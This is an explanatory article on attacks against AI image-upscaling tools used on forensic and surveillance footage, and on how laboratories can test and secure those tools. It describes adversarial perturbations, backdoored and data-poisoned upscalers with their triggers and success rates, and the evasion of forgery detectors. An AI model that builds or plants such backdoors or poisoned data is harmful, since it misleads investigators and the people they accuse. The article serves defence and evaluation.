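The whole picture in this attack is synthetic, so the attack does not hide a faint change in real footage. It also does not target an upscaler. It could matter if somebody submits a fabricated image as evidence and the system stores or searches a small copy while the investigator looks at the large one. An upscaler that receives only the 64-pixel image of a dog cannot detect that the full-size picture showed a guitar.

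### Does upscaling remove a perturbation or carry it along?

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed using an upscaler to protect a classifier. They reasoned that an adversarial perturbation moves an image slightly outside the range of natural pictures, and that an upscaler, having learned what natural pictures look like, should bring it back into that range, where the classifier works properly. Their method filters noise from the image and then upscales it. They reported strong protection against several well-known attacks, on the assumption that the attacker did not know about the defence.

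Much depends on that assumption. The upscaler they chose, EDSR, was one of the eight that Choi and colleagues attacked in the same year. A perturbation made for EDSR reduced its output to 16.14 dB. An upscaler may well disrupt a pattern designed to fool a classifier, but it also gives the attacker another model to target.

Even a perturbation made without knowledge of the upscaler can survive upscaling. In *Adversarial Images Against Super-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks for Free* (2022), Rajabi, Abbasi and colleagues wanted to protect people who share small photographs online from face recognition. They used their own small models to alter full-size photographs of celebrities, shrank the results, and then enlarged them with upscalers they had not used to make the perturbations. Because an upscaler is meant to recover the full-size picture from the small one, they expected it to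 recover the perturbation too.

They tested the results on a commercial service that names celebrities. With an upscaler called CAR at fourfold enlargement, the service recognised 86.16 percent of the clean faces and 0.5 percent of the altered ones. With another upscaler, RCAN, the figures were 33.05 and 0.4 percent, so most of the recognition failures with RCAN occurred even without tampering. The service still detected a face in more than 99 percent of the altered images. In the face test by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, detection accuracy fell to about 20 percent.

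An accuracy of 0.5 percent could mean that the service named the wrong person, which in an investigation would send police to a stranger, or that it named nobody, which would let a suspect escape notice. The perturbation that Rajabi and colleagues used on faces was also strong and visible, which is acceptable in a protected holiday photograph but would look suspicious in surveillance footage.

Their tests of fainter perturbations on photographs of objects gave more moderate results. They began with images that a classifier labelled correctly after upscaling. After they added the perturbation and upscaled with CAR four times, the classifier mislabelled 28 percent of the images at the weakest setting and 77 percent at the strongest. Here they made the perturbation for that same classifier, but results for a second one were similar.

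The type of upscaler probably matters. According to *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), earlier upscalers modify the pixels of the small image and can pass a perturbation on to the large one. A diffusion upscaler uses the small image only as a guide, which better isolates the output from the perturbation. The paper uses diffusion upscaling as one part of a defence. This approach has a drawback in forensic work, because a model that relies less on the recorded pixels has more freedom to hallucinate.

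*Can Adversarial Modifications Undermine Super-resolution Algorithms?* (Lunga and Sreehari, 2025), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, reports that attacks on classification models reduced accuracy by 20 percent for the best text classifiers and 30 percent for face recognition. These figures don't measure how such attacks affect an upscaled image.

Work on privacy and copyright could also bring altered pictures into an investigation by accident. Huang and colleagues suggest adding their perturbation to publishers' low-resolution previews so that nobody can upscale them into a usable copy. If an investigator collects such a preview from a website and enhances it, the output could be ruined.

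### Tampering with a reference picture

Some upscalers also take a sharp reference image and borrow texture from it. For a blurred night recording, an operator might supply a clear daytime photograph of the same street. Dai and Jiang (2026), in *RefSR-Adv*, altered only the reference image and left the footage unchanged. A hash of the recording would still match, and few people would think to inspect the reference.

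Dai and Jiang tested four such upscalers at fourfold enlargement. In the worst-affected model, the altered reference lowered the output's PSNR, measured against the true image, from 27.76 to 17.12 dB. Random noise of the same maximum strength lowered it by only 0.14 dB, so the damage came from how the changes were chosen, not from their size. Two of the models lost only 3 to 5 dB. Dai and Jiang point out that both shrink the reference during processing, which filters out much of the fine pattern.

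The attack was stronger when the reference closely resembled the footage. The same upscaler lost 10.64 dB with a close match and 8.63 dB without one, because the model uses more of a reference that matches well. The overall shapes in the output stayed correct, since those come from the footage, but the texture was damaged. Like the main attack by Huang and colleagues, this one was meant to spoil the image, not to insert a chosen detail. Whoever hashes the recording should therefore also hash every other image that goes into the upscaler.

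### Obstacles outside the laboratory

Nearly all the strongest results assume the attacker has the exact upscaler, including its internal parameters. That is realistic for a model anyone can download, if the attacker knows which one the laboratory uses. It is less realistic for a commercial product whose users often can't tell what it contains.

An attacker who doesn't have the upscaler that will be used can prepare the footage on a different one, but the effect may be weaker. Huang and colleagues tested this with five arbitrary-scale upscalers. When they used the same model for preparing and testing, the fourfold outputs were between 12 and 17 dB, a typical error of roughly 34 to 62 levels in 255. When they used different models, the outputs were between 22 and 27 dB, or roughly 11 to 20 levels. Errors of that size would still be visible in many images but would not ruin them. The researchers'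 method also can't be used on upscalers with a fixed factor.

In the earlier tests by Choi and colleagues, how well an attack transferred depended heavily on the model receiving the altered images. Images prepared for RCAN left EDSR's output at 30.57 dB, just above their threshold for visually identical pictures. Images prepared for any of the other seven models brought ESRGAN's output down to between 15 and 19 dB. All of these transfers only spoiled the output. Transferring a forged digit is likely to be harder, since the second model would have to make the same specific mistake.

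None of these attacks on upscalers was tested on a diffusion model. Dai and Jiang excluded diffusion models because the random starting noise makes them work so differently, and the other two studies used older types of model. As realistic upscaling moves towards diffusion, the published figures become less relevant to the tools investigators are likely to meet.

Camera noise and compression also hinder attackers, but how much depends on the stage at which they intervene. A pattern on a jacket or a number plate would have to survive changes in distance, angle and light, then the camera's processing, and then the recorder's compression. Someone who alters the exported file avoids all of that. An attacker who changes the frames inside the recorder before it compresses them has only the compression to overcome.

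Some evidence suggests that faint perturbations are fragile. When Choi and colleagues shrank the altered images by one pixel and resized them back, EDSR's output improved from 16.14 to 25.01 dB. Compression discards the kind of fine detail these patterns rely on, so Dai and Jiang recommend recompressing reference pictures, but they did not test this. Mustafa and colleagues cite earlier work which found that JPEG compression alone is far from an effective defence for classifiers. An attacker who expects compression can also account for it when computing the change. The published tests used still images, so the effect of video compression on these attacks is unknown.

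Computing time is a smaller problem for an attacker. Huang and colleagues needed about 4.6 seconds per image on one professional graphics card, with test images only about 100 pixels on each side. At that rate, a minute of video at 25 frames per second would take almost two hours. That is manageable for a short exported clip but not for a live camera, where an attacker would need something like the fixed pattern that works on many images.

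A person who can alter the file could also paint a different digit into it. Adversarial changes are worth the extra trouble only if somebody will examine the small image closely, because they leave it looking right. Retraining an upscaler on attacked images makes it somewhat less sensitive to them. An attacker who can tamper with the model, as Duba-Sullivan and colleagues did, does not need access to the footage. Repeating the upscaling is a poor check for altered footage, because a second examiner who runs the same file through the same upscaler may well get the same false 89. An enlargement by bicubic interpolation should stay close to what the small image shows.

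## Altered upscaling models and altered outputs

An attacker who can't reach the footage may be able to tamper with the upscaler or its output instead. In one laboratory test, an altered upscaler made a vehicle classifier label 80 percent of war planes as tractor trailers, with no loss of PSNR. Retouching the output, or running the upscaler repeatedly and choosing one of the results, takes far less skill than altering the model.

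### How a downloaded model can carry hostile behaviour

An upscaler consists of program code and a file of parameters, the numbers its developers adjusted during training. The code performs the same operations on the pixels whether or not someone has tampered with the parameters. A user can't tell from reading the parameters how the upscaler will treat a particular kind of image.

Before a parameter file reaches a police laboratory, many people and organizations may handle it, including the original developer, the website that hosts it, someone who adapted it and uploaded a new version, and a company that built it into a product. Any of them could alter it. An attacker with no access to the model can instead publish training images that include harmful examples and wait for a developer to use them.

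*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a paper about a similar threat to language models, notes that researchers have found files on public model-sharing sites that run malicious code when loaded. Scanners and safer file formats now guard against such code, but they don't examine how a model behaves once it is running. A matching hash doesn't help either if the publisher's copy was already compromised.

### AdvSR: a faithful image with the wrong label

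Duba-Sullivan and colleagues call their altered upscalers AdvSR. They started with three published models: SRCNN, a small early network; EDSR, a larger one; and SwinIR, a transformer. They then trained each model further, both to keep its output close to the true sharp image, as is normal, and to influence the label that a separate classifier, YOLOv11, gave to that output. Training rewarded the correct label for most kinds of object, but rewarded the label "tractor trailer" for a "war plane".

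The upscaler learned to add faint detail to images of planes that makes the unchanged classifier label them as lorries. Because the plane itself triggers this behaviour, the attacker doesn't need access to the footage or to know which footage the user will enhance. But the attacker does need the classifier during training, since the second aim depends on its outputs. Whether the attack would work on a different classifier is an open question.

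Duba-Sullivan and colleagues compared each altered model with a clean one given the same extra training without the second aim. They tested the models with a five-class classifier and a twenty-class classifier.

| Upscaler and number of classes | War planes labelled "tractor trailer", clean / altered | War planes given any wrong label, clean / altered | PSNR, clean / altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN, 5 | 4% / 82% | 4% / 82% | 26.59 / 25.99 dB |
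| EDSR, 5 | 4% / 68% | 4% / 68% | 27.50 / 26.31 dB |
| SwinIR, 5 | 4% / 80% | 4% / 80% | 27.34 / 27.59 dB |
| SRCNN, 20 | 0% / 24% | 12% / 40% | 26.12 / 23.44 dB |
| EDSR, 20 | 0% / 14% | 10% / 34% | 26.85 / 20.33 dB |
| SwinIR, 20 | 0% / 26% | 10% / 60% | 26.05 / 20.57 dB |

With five classes, the classifier labelled every plane it got wrong as a tractor trailer. The test used only 50 planes, so the difference between 80 and 82 percent is one image. The classifier still labelled at least 97 percent of the other objects correctly, so a user who tried the tool on a few cars would probably have noticed nothing. The altered SwinIR had a slightly higher PSNR than the clean one, so anyone choosing between them on that measure would have picked the altered model, but its images contained subtle flaws along edges and in plain backgrounds.

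The attack was much less precise with twenty classes. The images had distorted colours and visible flaws, and the squared error of SwinIR's images more than tripled. The classifier still gave 60 percent of the planes some wrong label, which could be enough for an attacker who only wants to hide them. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues suggest that the larger classifier may be harder to fool. They also note that planes made up only 5 percent of the training images in this test, against 20 percent in the smaller one, which may have made the two aims harder to balance.

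An earlier experiment suggests that the number of classes is not the whole explanation. Reid, Duba-Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Adversarial Attacks in Super-Resolution Models*, used a classifier with more than forty classes. It correctly labelled 82 percent of war planes in sharp photographs. In the altered upscaler's output, it labelled only 10 percent correctly and called 36 percent trailer trucks. A version of the upscaler from later in the same training run produced more faithful images but a weaker attack, with 36 percent of planes labelled correctly. The experiment compared the altered output with sharp photographs, not with a clean upscaler's output, so ordinary upscaling errors may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

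The same laboratory has since refined the attack. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026) write that the new version works against classifiers with more classes, is harder to see and accepts images of any size. They give no success rates because their paper is about detecting the altered images. In their three examples, the classifier chose the wrong label with at least 97 percent confidence. Abstention, where a classifier refuses to answer when its confidence is too low, would not have stopped those errors.

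These test conditions still differ from those of a surveillance case. The February 2026 study tested one pair of classes and one classifier, on photographs that the researchers had blurred and shrunk to half size. It included no faces or number plates, and it tested no defences, such as retraining the altered model on clean images. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues say that an attacker could adapt the second aim to other tasks. Face recognition looks harder to attack this way, because a recogniser compares a face with a database whose contents the attacker may not know.

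A person who looks at an AdvSR image still sees a plane, so the attack is most dangerous when software filters what people see. If a program searches a week of video for one type of vehicle and shows an analyst only the matches, the analyst may never see the mislabeled frame.

### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

Unlike AdvSR, a backdoored upscaler needs a trigger, so the attacker has to tamper with the model and later with an image that someone feeds into it.

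*I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied an attack in which someone trains a model and offers it for download. The trigger was a faint pattern that changed no pixel value by more than 15 levels out of 255. When an input image contained the pattern, the model output a picture of a bug instead of the scene. For the upscaler ESRGAN, the output's structural similarity to the bug picture was 0.997, on a scale where 1 means identical. On images without the pattern, the backdoored model did about as well as a clean one.

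Jiang and colleagues also tried a patch in the corner of the image as the trigger. It worked almost perfectly on the upscaler MIRNet, with a similarity of 0.996, but poorly on ESRGAN, with 0.27. A person might print a patch and hold it up to a camera, whereas adding a faint pattern across the whole frame would require access to the video file. However, the researchers added their patches digitally, so the experiment doesn't show whether a printed one would work.

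An investigator who upscales an image of a car park and gets a picture of a bug will know something is wrong. A second experiment produced a less obvious result, but it used models that remove noise from images, not upscalers. When the trigger was present, these models hid a pattern in an otherwise normal-looking output. The attackers designed the pattern using one classifier, but three others mislabelled 72 to 86 percent of the altered images. Those three also mislabelled 28 to 36 percent of ordinary images from clean models. The attack was untargeted, meaning it aimed to cause any wrong label, not a particular one.

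Two tests suggest that a backdoor can be hard to remove. The backdoors in the noise-removal models remained almost fully effective after fifty more rounds of training on clean images, so a laboratory that adapts a downloaded model to its own cameras may not remove its backdoor. Compressing the input damaged the models' normal output more than it weakened the backdoor.

In *BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the attackers publish altered training data without touching the model. Some of the small images contain a trigger, and the matching sharp images have been changed. Earlier attacks replaced those sharp images with an obviously unrelated picture, which anyone checking the data could spot. Guo and colleagues altered them slightly, so that they would resemble the attacker's target picture to a neural network but still look like the original scene to a person. Images from the earlier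 method measured 5.25 dB against the originals, while those from *BadSR* measured 28.97 dB. The *BadSR* figure is just below the 30 dB that Choi and colleagues treat as visually identical, so a careful check might still find some of the altered images.

The researchers altered a tenth of the training images and tested five types of upscaler. A separate checking model recognised the target in the outputs from between 81 and 90 percent of triggered images. The outputs contained features of the target picture rather than a complete copy, but this was enough to make classifiers fail on 67 to 79 percent of them and object detectors on 62 to 70 percent, counting any error as a success for the attacker.

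Guo and colleagues computed the trigger separately for each image, which took about 71 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. That is quick for a single still, but at the same rate, one minute of video at 25 frames per second would take more than 29 hours.

In *BadRefSR*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the trigger in the sharp reference picture, which Dai and Jiang also attacked. The *BadRefSR* trigger, however, makes the upscaler output a picture that the attacker chose in advance. The researchers altered 20 percent of the training examples and tried six triggers on two upscalers.

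On the upscaler MASA-SR, a photo filter was the most effective trigger. In the main test set, it produced a near copy of the chosen picture, measuring 30.76 dB against it. Without a trigger, the altered model's outputs scored only 0.83 dB lower than a clean model's. A uniform colour shift failed as a trigger, possibly because MASA-SR's training already includes random colour changes. Yang and colleagues describe most of their triggers as successful, but on the other upscaler, TTSR, no trigger brought the output above 16.3 dB, which is far from the chosen picture.

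| Attack | What the attacker alters beforehand | What must be in the input later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSR, by Duba-Sullivan and colleagues | The upscaler's training | An object of the chosen kind | A normal-looking image that a classifier mislabels |
| Jiang and colleagues | The upscaler's training | A faint pattern or a patch | An unrelated picture |
| Guo and colleagues | The training images | A faint pattern computed for that image | An image with features of a chosen picture |
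| Yang and colleagues | The training images | A trigger in the reference picture | A chosen picture, on one of two upscalers |

These backdoors produce the same picture for every triggered image, and the attacker has to choose that picture before the model is trained. They would be a poor way to put a suspect in a particular street at a particular time, because the background would not match. An attacker could more realistically use them to spoil an image or mislead a recogniser.

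### Editing an image after upscaling

Someone can edit the output without knowing how the upscaler works. With current generative tools, they can mark part of a picture, type what should appear there and get a realistic result. They could add a logo to a jacket and describe the whole picture as "enhanced". People expect an enhanced image to contain detail that isn't visible in the recording, so the logo may not seem suspicious. If anyone does question it, the person who added it can blame the upscaler.

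Comparing the enhanced image with the original will expose a large edit, such as an added person. It may miss a small one, such as a stroke that turns a 3 into an 8, and it can also miss the upscaler's own mistakes. Rerunning the same tool on the original with the same settings is a more reliable check. If the tool always gives the same output for the same input, any difference from the filed image points to a later change. For a tool that starts from random noise, the examiner also needs the seed used to generate that noise.

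Software that looks for signs of editing is much less reliable after machine-learning upscaling. In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested three programs that mark the altered area of an image, using photographs in which generative tools had replaced part of the scene. They scored the programs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the program marked exactly the right pixels. Processing the photographs with the upscaler Real-ESRGAN lowered CAT-Net's score from 0.87 to 0.07, TruFor's from 0.78 to 0.22 and MMFusion's from 0.69 to 0.18. Bicubic interpolation lowered the scores by no more than 0.14. The programs rely on pixel-level traces, and Real-ESRGAN replaces the original pixels with its own.

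Programs that judge whether a whole image is synthetic gave mixed results. Mareen and colleagues measured how often each program rated a synthetic image as more likely to be synthetic than a genuine one, so a score of 0.5 is equivalent to chance. At the stronger of two upscaling settings, PatchCraft fell from 0.95 to 0.48 and B-Free from 0.92 to 0.84, while SPAI-ITW improved from 0.65 to 0.83. The test images were ordinary web photographs, not compressed surveillance video, on which the programs might do worse even before upscaling.

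An officer who upscales footage in good faith can also erase the traces of someone else's earlier edit. An examiner should therefore run forgery detectors on the original file, and shouldn't treat a clean result on an enhanced image as evidence that nobody edited the footage. Mareen and colleagues cite earlier work on the opposite error, in which detectors of synthetic images flagged genuine photographs after generative processing that left their content unchanged.

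### Choosing among repeated outputs

An operator can run a non-deterministic tool twenty times and file only one of the images, unedited. Its hash will match, and a second examiner who starts from the same random noise will reproduce it exactly, but nothing in the file will show that the operator made nineteen other versions.

Selection can make weak evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose a tool has a 30 percent chance of producing a face that resembles the suspect if the suspect really is in the footage, and a 5 percent chance if somebody else is. A resemblance in a single run is then six times as likely if the suspect is the person shown. If the operator makes $n$ independent runs and files a resembling face whenever at least one appears, the ratio becomes

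$$\frac{1-(1-0.30)^n}{1-(1-0.05)^n}$$

The ratio is about 3.7 with five runs and about 1.6 with twenty. It approaches 1 as the number of runs grows, because at least one run will almost always produce a resemblance, whoever was in front of the camera. A court that doesn't know about the other runs would still treat the image as if the ratio were six.

The discarded images would help correct this. With the same invented percentages, about six of the twenty faces should resemble the suspect if the suspect was there, and about one if not. Real percentages would depend on the footage, the tool and how common the suspect's features are in the tool's training photographs. The count alone therefore couldn't establish whether the suspect was there, but it would show whether the filed image was typical.

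An operator who doesn't intend to deceive anyone can have much the same effect as one who does. Someone who has already seen a photograph of the suspect may keep adjusting the tool until the face "looks right". A tool that always gives the same output for the same input doesn't prevent this, because the operator can still try another frame, a tighter crop, a different setting or a different product. To judge how much selection took place, an examiner needs a record of every attempt.

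### Attacks outside the laboratory

The attacks on upscaling models in these studies were all laboratory demonstrations. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues describe AdvSR as a proof of concept, and neither they nor the three backdoor papers cite a case of anyone using an altered upscaler against a working system. The closest real-world evidence is that attackers have distributed files containing malicious code on public model-sharing sites, but the known files attack the computer that loads them rather than secretly changing a model's output.

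The lack of reported cases of altered models is only slightly reassuring, because a model like the five-class SwinIR would pass an ordinary image-quality check and leave no trace in the footage. Police offices have already released altered pictures, as in League City and Martin County, so uncontrolled editing is the better-documented risk for an ordinary police office. A laboratory that sends thousands of upscaled images straight to a recogniser has more reason to worry about where its model came from.

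## Testing and securing an upscaling tool

Nobody can tell from an upscaler's parameters how it will change a particular image, so a laboratory that wants to use one has to test it. Ideally, the laboratory does this before using the tool in casework, on footage whose true content it knows. Checks made during casework can reveal some errors, but they can't show that an enhanced image is right, because there is no true image to compare it with.

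### Origin, version and random seed

The simplest check is to get the model from its original developer and compare the file's hash with the published one. This detects a file that was damaged or replaced after publication, but it misses anything built in earlier, such as the targeted mislabelling in the AdvSR models by Duba-Sullivan and colleagues.

Test results apply only to the version the laboratory tested. A cloud service may replace its model without telling users, so a buyer needs a setting or contract that locks the version. If the model starts from random noise, the laboratory also has to fix and record the seed so that another examiner can reproduce the image, including any mistakes.

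A change made only to save computing time can still alter the output. In *Super-resolution as Spatial Downscaling*, a study of satellite images, Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah (2026) converted an upscaler to faster 8-bit arithmetic. Its PSNR fell by at most 0.05 dB, but at twofold enlargement the mismatch between the input and the shrunken output rose from 0.21 to 0.37 brightness levels. The mismatch was still small, but PSNR barely reflected the increase, so a laboratory should repeat its full tests after changing hardware or speed settings.

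### Footage from the same kind of camera

Developers mostly test upscalers on clean photographs shrunk by a formula. A laboratory can get closer to casework by filming volunteers and known number plates with the same camera model, recorder settings, distances and lighting. It also needs sharp close-up pictures of the same faces and plates to check the results against. This test catches failures caused by compression, night-time noise or the camera's own processing. It misses a backdoor like the one Guo and colleagues built, because the footage is very unlikely to contain the trigger by chance.

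A surveillance camera may alter a face before an examiner receives the file. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment*, collected 5,004 face images from three widely used Huawei and Hikvision camera models, all of which have a built-in face enhancement mode that switches on automatically in poor conditions. The "original" file from such a camera can therefore contain hallucinated detail, so a laboratory should find out whether the mode was on.

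The same researchers had 100 people rate the images, with at least 25 ratings per image. The ratings included "fidelity", meaning how free the face was from unnatural or hallucinated content. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the ratings without a true image for comparison, so an examiner could use it in casework. It could catch a misshapen eye, but a natural-looking face of the wrong person could score well. They also discarded faces smaller than 96 by 96 pixels, the ones investigators are most tempted to upscale.

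### Results for each class and group

Average accuracy can hide a complete failure on a rare kind of image. In the five-class test by Duba-Sullivan and colleagues, the altered SwinIR model cut the classifier's accuracy on war planes from 96 to 20 percent. Accuracy on the other classes stayed at 98.0 percent. If planes make up 1 percent of a laboratory's test images, its overall accuracy with the clean and the altered model is

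$$0.01\times 96 + 0.99\times 98.0 = 97.98\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01\times 20 + 0.99\times 98.0 = 97.22\%$$

In a test of 1,000 images, this is a difference of about eight correct answers, which a buyer could easily attribute to chance. In the researchers' test, planes made up a fifth of the images, so the same failure would lower overall accuracy from 97.6 to 82.4 percent. Reporting accuracy separately for each class reveals the problem whatever the mix of images.

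Each class also needs enough images. If a tool makes no errors on ten images of planes, its true error rate on planes could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. With fifty images and no errors, the limit is about 6 percent. Testing each class separately still doesn't cover classes the laboratory left out, and the attacker chooses which class to target.

An overall error rate can also hide a high error rate for one group of people. Suppose a tool produces a misleading face for 20 percent of older women and 2 percent of everyone else. If older women are 5 percent of the test group, the overall error rate is 2.9 percent, which looks acceptable. A laboratory should therefore test each group by age, sex and skin tone, and count false matches and false non-matches separately. Jiang, Sun and colleagues list a collection of about 40,000 face photographs designed to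 reduce skin-tone and gender bias, but the photographs come from the internet, so they can't replace footage from the relevant camera.

### Interpolation and a second model

Comparing the trained model's output with a bicubic enlargement of the same footage shows what the model has added. If one stroke of a digit appears only in the model's output, that stroke depends on the model. The stroke may still be real, because a good model also sharpens real strokes that interpolation leaves blurred.

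The comparison works for recognisers too. If a classifier labels the interpolated image a plane and the upscaled one a lorry, the laboratory has a reason to investigate. This could expose an AdvSR model if the classifier can still recognise planes in interpolated images.

Comparing trained upscaling with interpolation also shows whether its benefit justifies the risk. When Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah classified land use in satellite images, trained upscaling changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +3.1 percentage points relative to bicubic interpolation. Only 7 of their 24 comparisons were statistically significant. The benefit depends heavily on the task. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, upscaling unaltered images helped face detection far more than text reading.

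Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah also upscaled two versions of an unchanged scene that differed only in slight noise or in JPEG compression. Trained upscalers increased the difference to 1.3 to 1.5 times its original size, while bicubic interpolation reduced it to 0.82 to 0.86 times. Ordinary sharpening also increased the difference. After fourfold enlargement of the compressed versions, change-detection software flagged 5.8 to 8.8 percent of the unchanged patches with trained upscaling and 3.2 percent with interpolation. An examiner who compares a jacket in two upscaled recordings could therefore find differences that came from compression and the upscaler.

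A second upscaler is useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. It may well expose altered footage, because the attacks by Huang and colleagues did much less damage on upscalers they didn't target, so the two enlargements would probably differ enough to raise questions. A clean second model could also expose an altered first one, unless both came from the same compromised source.

Ordinary errors are more likely to coincide, because some images are hard for every model. *Hallucination Score* reports an average correlation of 0.34 between the hallucination ratings of different diffusion upscalers on the same images. The correlation with Swin2SR, which is not a generative model, was similar at 0.31. Suppose two tools each get 10 percent of characters wrong. Both would be wrong on 1 percent if their errors were independent, but on about 4 percent if the errors had a correlation of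 0.34. This is only a rough guide, because the published figure is for ratings of whole images.

Retraining the same network doesn't provide an independent check either. Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah trained copies from three random starting points and found that disagreement between the copies was only a weak sign of error. The second model should preferably be of a different type, made by another developer and trained on different photographs.

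### Shrinking the output

An examiner can check an enhanced image by shrinking it to the size of the recording and comparing the two. This exposes gross failures, such as a backdoored model that outputs a picture of a bug, a strong colour shift, or an added object that covers many recorded pixels. A match is much weaker evidence that the enhanced image is accurate, and a wrong image can even match the recording more closely than a nearly right one.

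Suppose a recorded pixel is the average of four fine points whose true values are 50, 150, 150 and 50. The camera records 100. Two upscalers then try to restore the four points:

| Output | Average after shrinking | Mismatch with the recording | Error at each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 160, 160, 60 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 150, 50, 50, 150 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The first output has the right pattern and is slightly too bright, but the check flags it. The second has dark and light reversed, and it passes perfectly. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) gives the general rule. If $A$ is the shrinking step, $X$ is the true image and $v$ is any detail that disappears on shrinking, so that $Av=0$, then

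$$A(X+v) = AX$$

In the example, $v$ is the pattern +100, −100, −100, +100, which averages to zero. The check cannot detect $v$ with any threshold or measuring method, because the true and false images produce identical pixels.

When Nuakoh and Afrifa-Yamoah shrank upscaled satellite images, at least 99.7 percent of the squared error disappeared. Forcing a near-exact match between the output and the recording removed less than 0.4 percent of the error. Some upscalers build in this correction and so always pass a check against the recording. A vendor who cites the match as proof of accuracy is therefore offering very little evidence.

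They also knew the exact shrinking formula and assumed no noise. With a real camera, the examiner seldom knows the blur and compression precisely, so even a perfect enlargement could leave a mismatch. A laboratory should therefore measure the usual size of the mismatch on its own test footage before it treats a larger one as suspicious.

### Scoring hallucinated detail

A laboratory that has the true image can measure how much false detail a tool adds. *Hallucination Score*, published in July 2025, introduced a measure of the same name that relies on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that accepts images. GPT-4o receives the small, upscaled and true images, with instructions to give a score from 1 (severe hallucinations) to 5 (none) and a reason for it. The instructions exclude blur from what counts as hallucination.

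Eleven people rated 276 images from three diffusion upscalers on the same scale as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's scores agreed moderately with the average human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). Its scores differed from the human average by about as much as individual raters' scores did.

*VHA*, published in October 2026, breaks the judgement into many small questions. A model that handles images and text lists visible items in the true image, including objects, writing, colours and textures. It then writes a question and a short answer about each, such as "8" for the number on a door. The next step measures how strongly an image $I$ supports the answer $a$ to a question $q$:

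$$s(I;q,a) = \ell(I;q,a) - \ell(\varnothing;q,a)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to the words of the answer, with the image in the first term and without it in the second. Subtracting the second term discounts answers that the model could have guessed from the question alone. If $s$ is high for the true image and much lower for the upscaled one, the upscaler has probably lost or changed that item. The method then repeats this with questions about the upscaled image to find items that the upscaler added. The final score combines the drops in both directions.

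In the accompanying study, 200 people rated hallucinations in 540 images from six generative upscalers. Each image received about twenty ratings.

| Measure | Rank correlation with human ratings | Needs the true image? |
|---|---|---|
| VHA+, a small network trained to predict VHA | 0.659 | Yes |
| VHA | 0.618 | Yes |
| Hallucination Score instructions, run on VHA's model | 0.543 | Yes |
| PSNR | 0.162 | Yes |
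| LPIPS, which compares features found by a neural network | 0.083 | Yes |
| SSIM, which compares local structure | 0.010 | Yes |
| MUSIQ, which rates visual quality | −0.008 | No |

The standard measures hardly reflect what people regard as hallucination. In one example from *VHA*, PSNR gave the better score to an image in which a building had become a rock formation. *Hallucination Score* tested four upscalers and found that images with higher MUSIQ ratings tended to contain slightly more hallucination, with a correlation of −0.23 between the two scores. Human quality ratings can mislead in the same way. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of AI-processed brain scans in which raters judged 94.5 percent of the sequences good or fair, although 84.8 percent contained new artefacts.

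A low level of hallucination doesn't make an image useful, however. Plain bicubic enlargement scored 4.67 out of 5 on the Hallucination Score's main test set, higher than any of the trained upscalers, because it blurs the image without adding false objects. VHA also averages over many questions, so one wrong digit in an otherwise accurate street scene may barely change the result, even if the whole case depends on that digit.

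Developers can also train an upscaler to improve a particular score. The VHA researchers fine-tuned an upscaler called VOSR to lower its VHA+ score, which fell by 31 percent on one test set. Its score on the full VHA method, which they had not trained on directly, fell by only 7 percent. A buyer should ask which scores the developer optimised and test the tool with a different one.

Both hallucination measures need the true image, so a laboratory can use them to choose a tool but not to judge an enhanced image in a case. *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformalized Generative Models* (2025) offers a partial alternative, a mask that marks the parts of an upscaled image that a user can trust. Developers set the mask's threshold using images kept out of training, which gives the mask a statistical guarantee of accuracy. The guarantee holds on average over images like those used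 to set the threshold. It doesn't cover footage from a very different camera or ensure that the mask is right about a particular number plate.

### Defences against altered footage

Developers can make an upscaler less sensitive to adversarial perturbations by including altered images in its training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LIIF on 8,000 clean images and 100 altered ones. Its score on CLEVER, an estimate of how strongly small changes in the input can affect the output (lower is better), fell from 0.1645 to 0.1225. Fine-tuning on the clean images alone gave 0.1642, so nearly all of the improvement came from the altered images. Picture quality on normal images didn't suffer.

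The improvement is about a quarter, and Huang and colleagues do not report a new attack on the fine-tuned model. If the damage from an attack fell by the same proportion, an output that measured 16.6 dB would rise to only about 19 dB and would still be ruined. The result is encouraging for so few altered images, but it is far from showing that the model is safe.

Quality scores also need protection if a laboratory uses them to accept or reject images automatically. *BiRQA* (2026) describes a scoring model that agreed with human choices between pairs of images 79 percent of the time. An attacker with full access to the model cut this agreement to 35 percent. Training the model on altered images raised agreement under the same attack to 56 percent, but lowered it on clean images by about one percentage point.

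Another approach is to clean the footage before upscaling it, such as by compressing it or running it through a diffusion model. The published evidence comes mainly from image classifiers, and the results depend heavily on whether the attacker knew about the cleaning. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested cleaning by compression against attacks designed to defeat it, and warns that defences not tested this way often look stronger than they are. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) used a standard set of attacks that took no account of its cleaning step, so its results apply only to an attacker who doesn't expect cleaning. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* reports better protection for classifiers than earlier cleaning methods.

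Cleaning also changes the evidence, and a diffusion model used for cleaning can add false detail. An examiner could avoid relying on the cleaned image by upscaling both the original and a lightly compressed copy. If a digit differs between the two results, the reading is too unreliable to use, whether or not anyone attacked the footage.

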